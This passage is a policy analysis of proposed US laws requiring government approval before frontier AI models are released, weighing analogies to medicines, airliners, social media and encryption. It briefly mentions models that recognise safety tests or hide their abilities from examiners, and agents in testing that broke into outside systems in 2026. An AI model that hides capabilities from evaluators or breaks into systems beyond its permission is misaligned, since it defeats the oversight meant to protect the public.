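Hashim and colleagues compare it with two other proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models:

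- The MONITOR Act would set up a full licensing system. Independent organisations would do the testing.
- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations, but sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft with sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before staff or the public used them. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research.

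An earlier proposal from Hawley and Blumenthal would have required developers to submit their most powerful models for government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

Something like approval also exists in practice. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and launched it broadly only after the administration agreed. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that OpenAI had seen what the government did to Anthropic. Yet, as ML Strategies notes, the president's June 2026 executive order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. The MONITOR Act would therefore partly replace informal pressure with a law.

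### Should a developer need approval before release?

Five earlier technologies suggest different answers. What matters is the causal claim that each one supplies.

| Source | Approval beforehand? | Result | Causal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Yes, in the US since 1938 | Thalidomide never went on general sale there | Checking helps when buyers can't see a harm and nobody can undo it |
| Airliners | Yes | Flying became very safe, but two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people | Approval works if the checkers are competent and independent |
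| 1990s websites | No | Fast growth | If most harms are small and reversible, permission mainly costs time |
| Social media | No | Harms grew along with the platforms | Companies neglect harms that cost them little |
| Encryption | Yes, for exports | Determined users got it anyway | Approval achieves little if people can get the product elsewhere |

Schiff's comparison with social media supports having some rules, but it is weak support for requiring approval before release. The similar argument in the letter from ARI and other groups, that experience shows technology companies can't set their own safety rules, is also weak support. An inspector who tested Facebook before its launch in 2004 would have found a harmless student directory, because the serious harms came from its later size and design. Approval before release can prevent only harms that tests can reveal by then.

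Medicines are a better source of comparisons, though an imperfect one. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a US government reviewer, refused to approve thalidomide because she found the safety data inadequate, although she didn't know that the drug caused birth defects. Her questions delayed it until doctors abroad had discovered the harm, by which time it had injured more than 10,000 babies. The approval process therefore protected Americans partly because other countries had used the drug first. Delaying an AI model's release in the United States would protect Americans much less from a pathogen that someone designed with a model released elsewhere.

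Tests for AI can be less accurate when the harm they prevent is worse. Suppose that 5 of 100 advanced models would cause serious harm, and that tests catch 80% of these but also delay 10% of the safe ones. The regulator then stops 4 dangerous models and delays 9.5 safe ones on average. Requiring the tests is worthwhile if preventing one harm is worth more than about 2.4 needless delays. If models recognise the tests and the regulator catches only 20% of the dangerous ones, the threshold rises to 9.5 delays. Preventing a pandemic would justify that many delays, but preventing a few false refunds from a chatbot would not. Poor tests may also lead customers to trust an approved model more than they should.

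Tests of what a model can do are probably more useful here than tests of how it will behave. An examiner can check whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen, though the model might hide some of its ability. It is harder to predict what an agent will do over many hours in a setting that nobody anticipated.

It is easier to establish whether a release can be reversed, since that depends mainly on whether people can download the model. The medicine comparison is therefore strongest for downloadable models with dangerous abilities. For models that stay on a company's computers, a limited launch and the power to suspend access could provide much of the same protection with less delay. These measures would not be enough to prevent a harm that a single early user could cause.

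The encryption comparison is stronger if people can get an equally capable model from another country. A licence would then delay American companies and their customers without stopping attackers from getting the same capabilities. It could still give hospitals and software makers time to prepare if the foreign model arrived later. Regulators can check whether it would by measuring how far foreign models lag behind, which is more informative than arguing over whether AI resembles encryption.

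In the airliner case, American regulators had left much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing's own employees. Independent organisations under the MONITOR Act would be better placed to do the testing than a company's staff, but less so if developers could choose and pay the most lenient one.

Together, these facts support requiring approval before a developer releases a downloadable model that might give serious help with a biological or large cyber attack. The case for applying the same rule to every advanced model is weaker. Approval before release would also not have stopped the agents that broke into outside systems in 2026, because they were still in testing. The SAFE AI Act comes closer to addressing that problem by requiring tests before a company's own staff use a model. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and AI systems may be much more capable by then.
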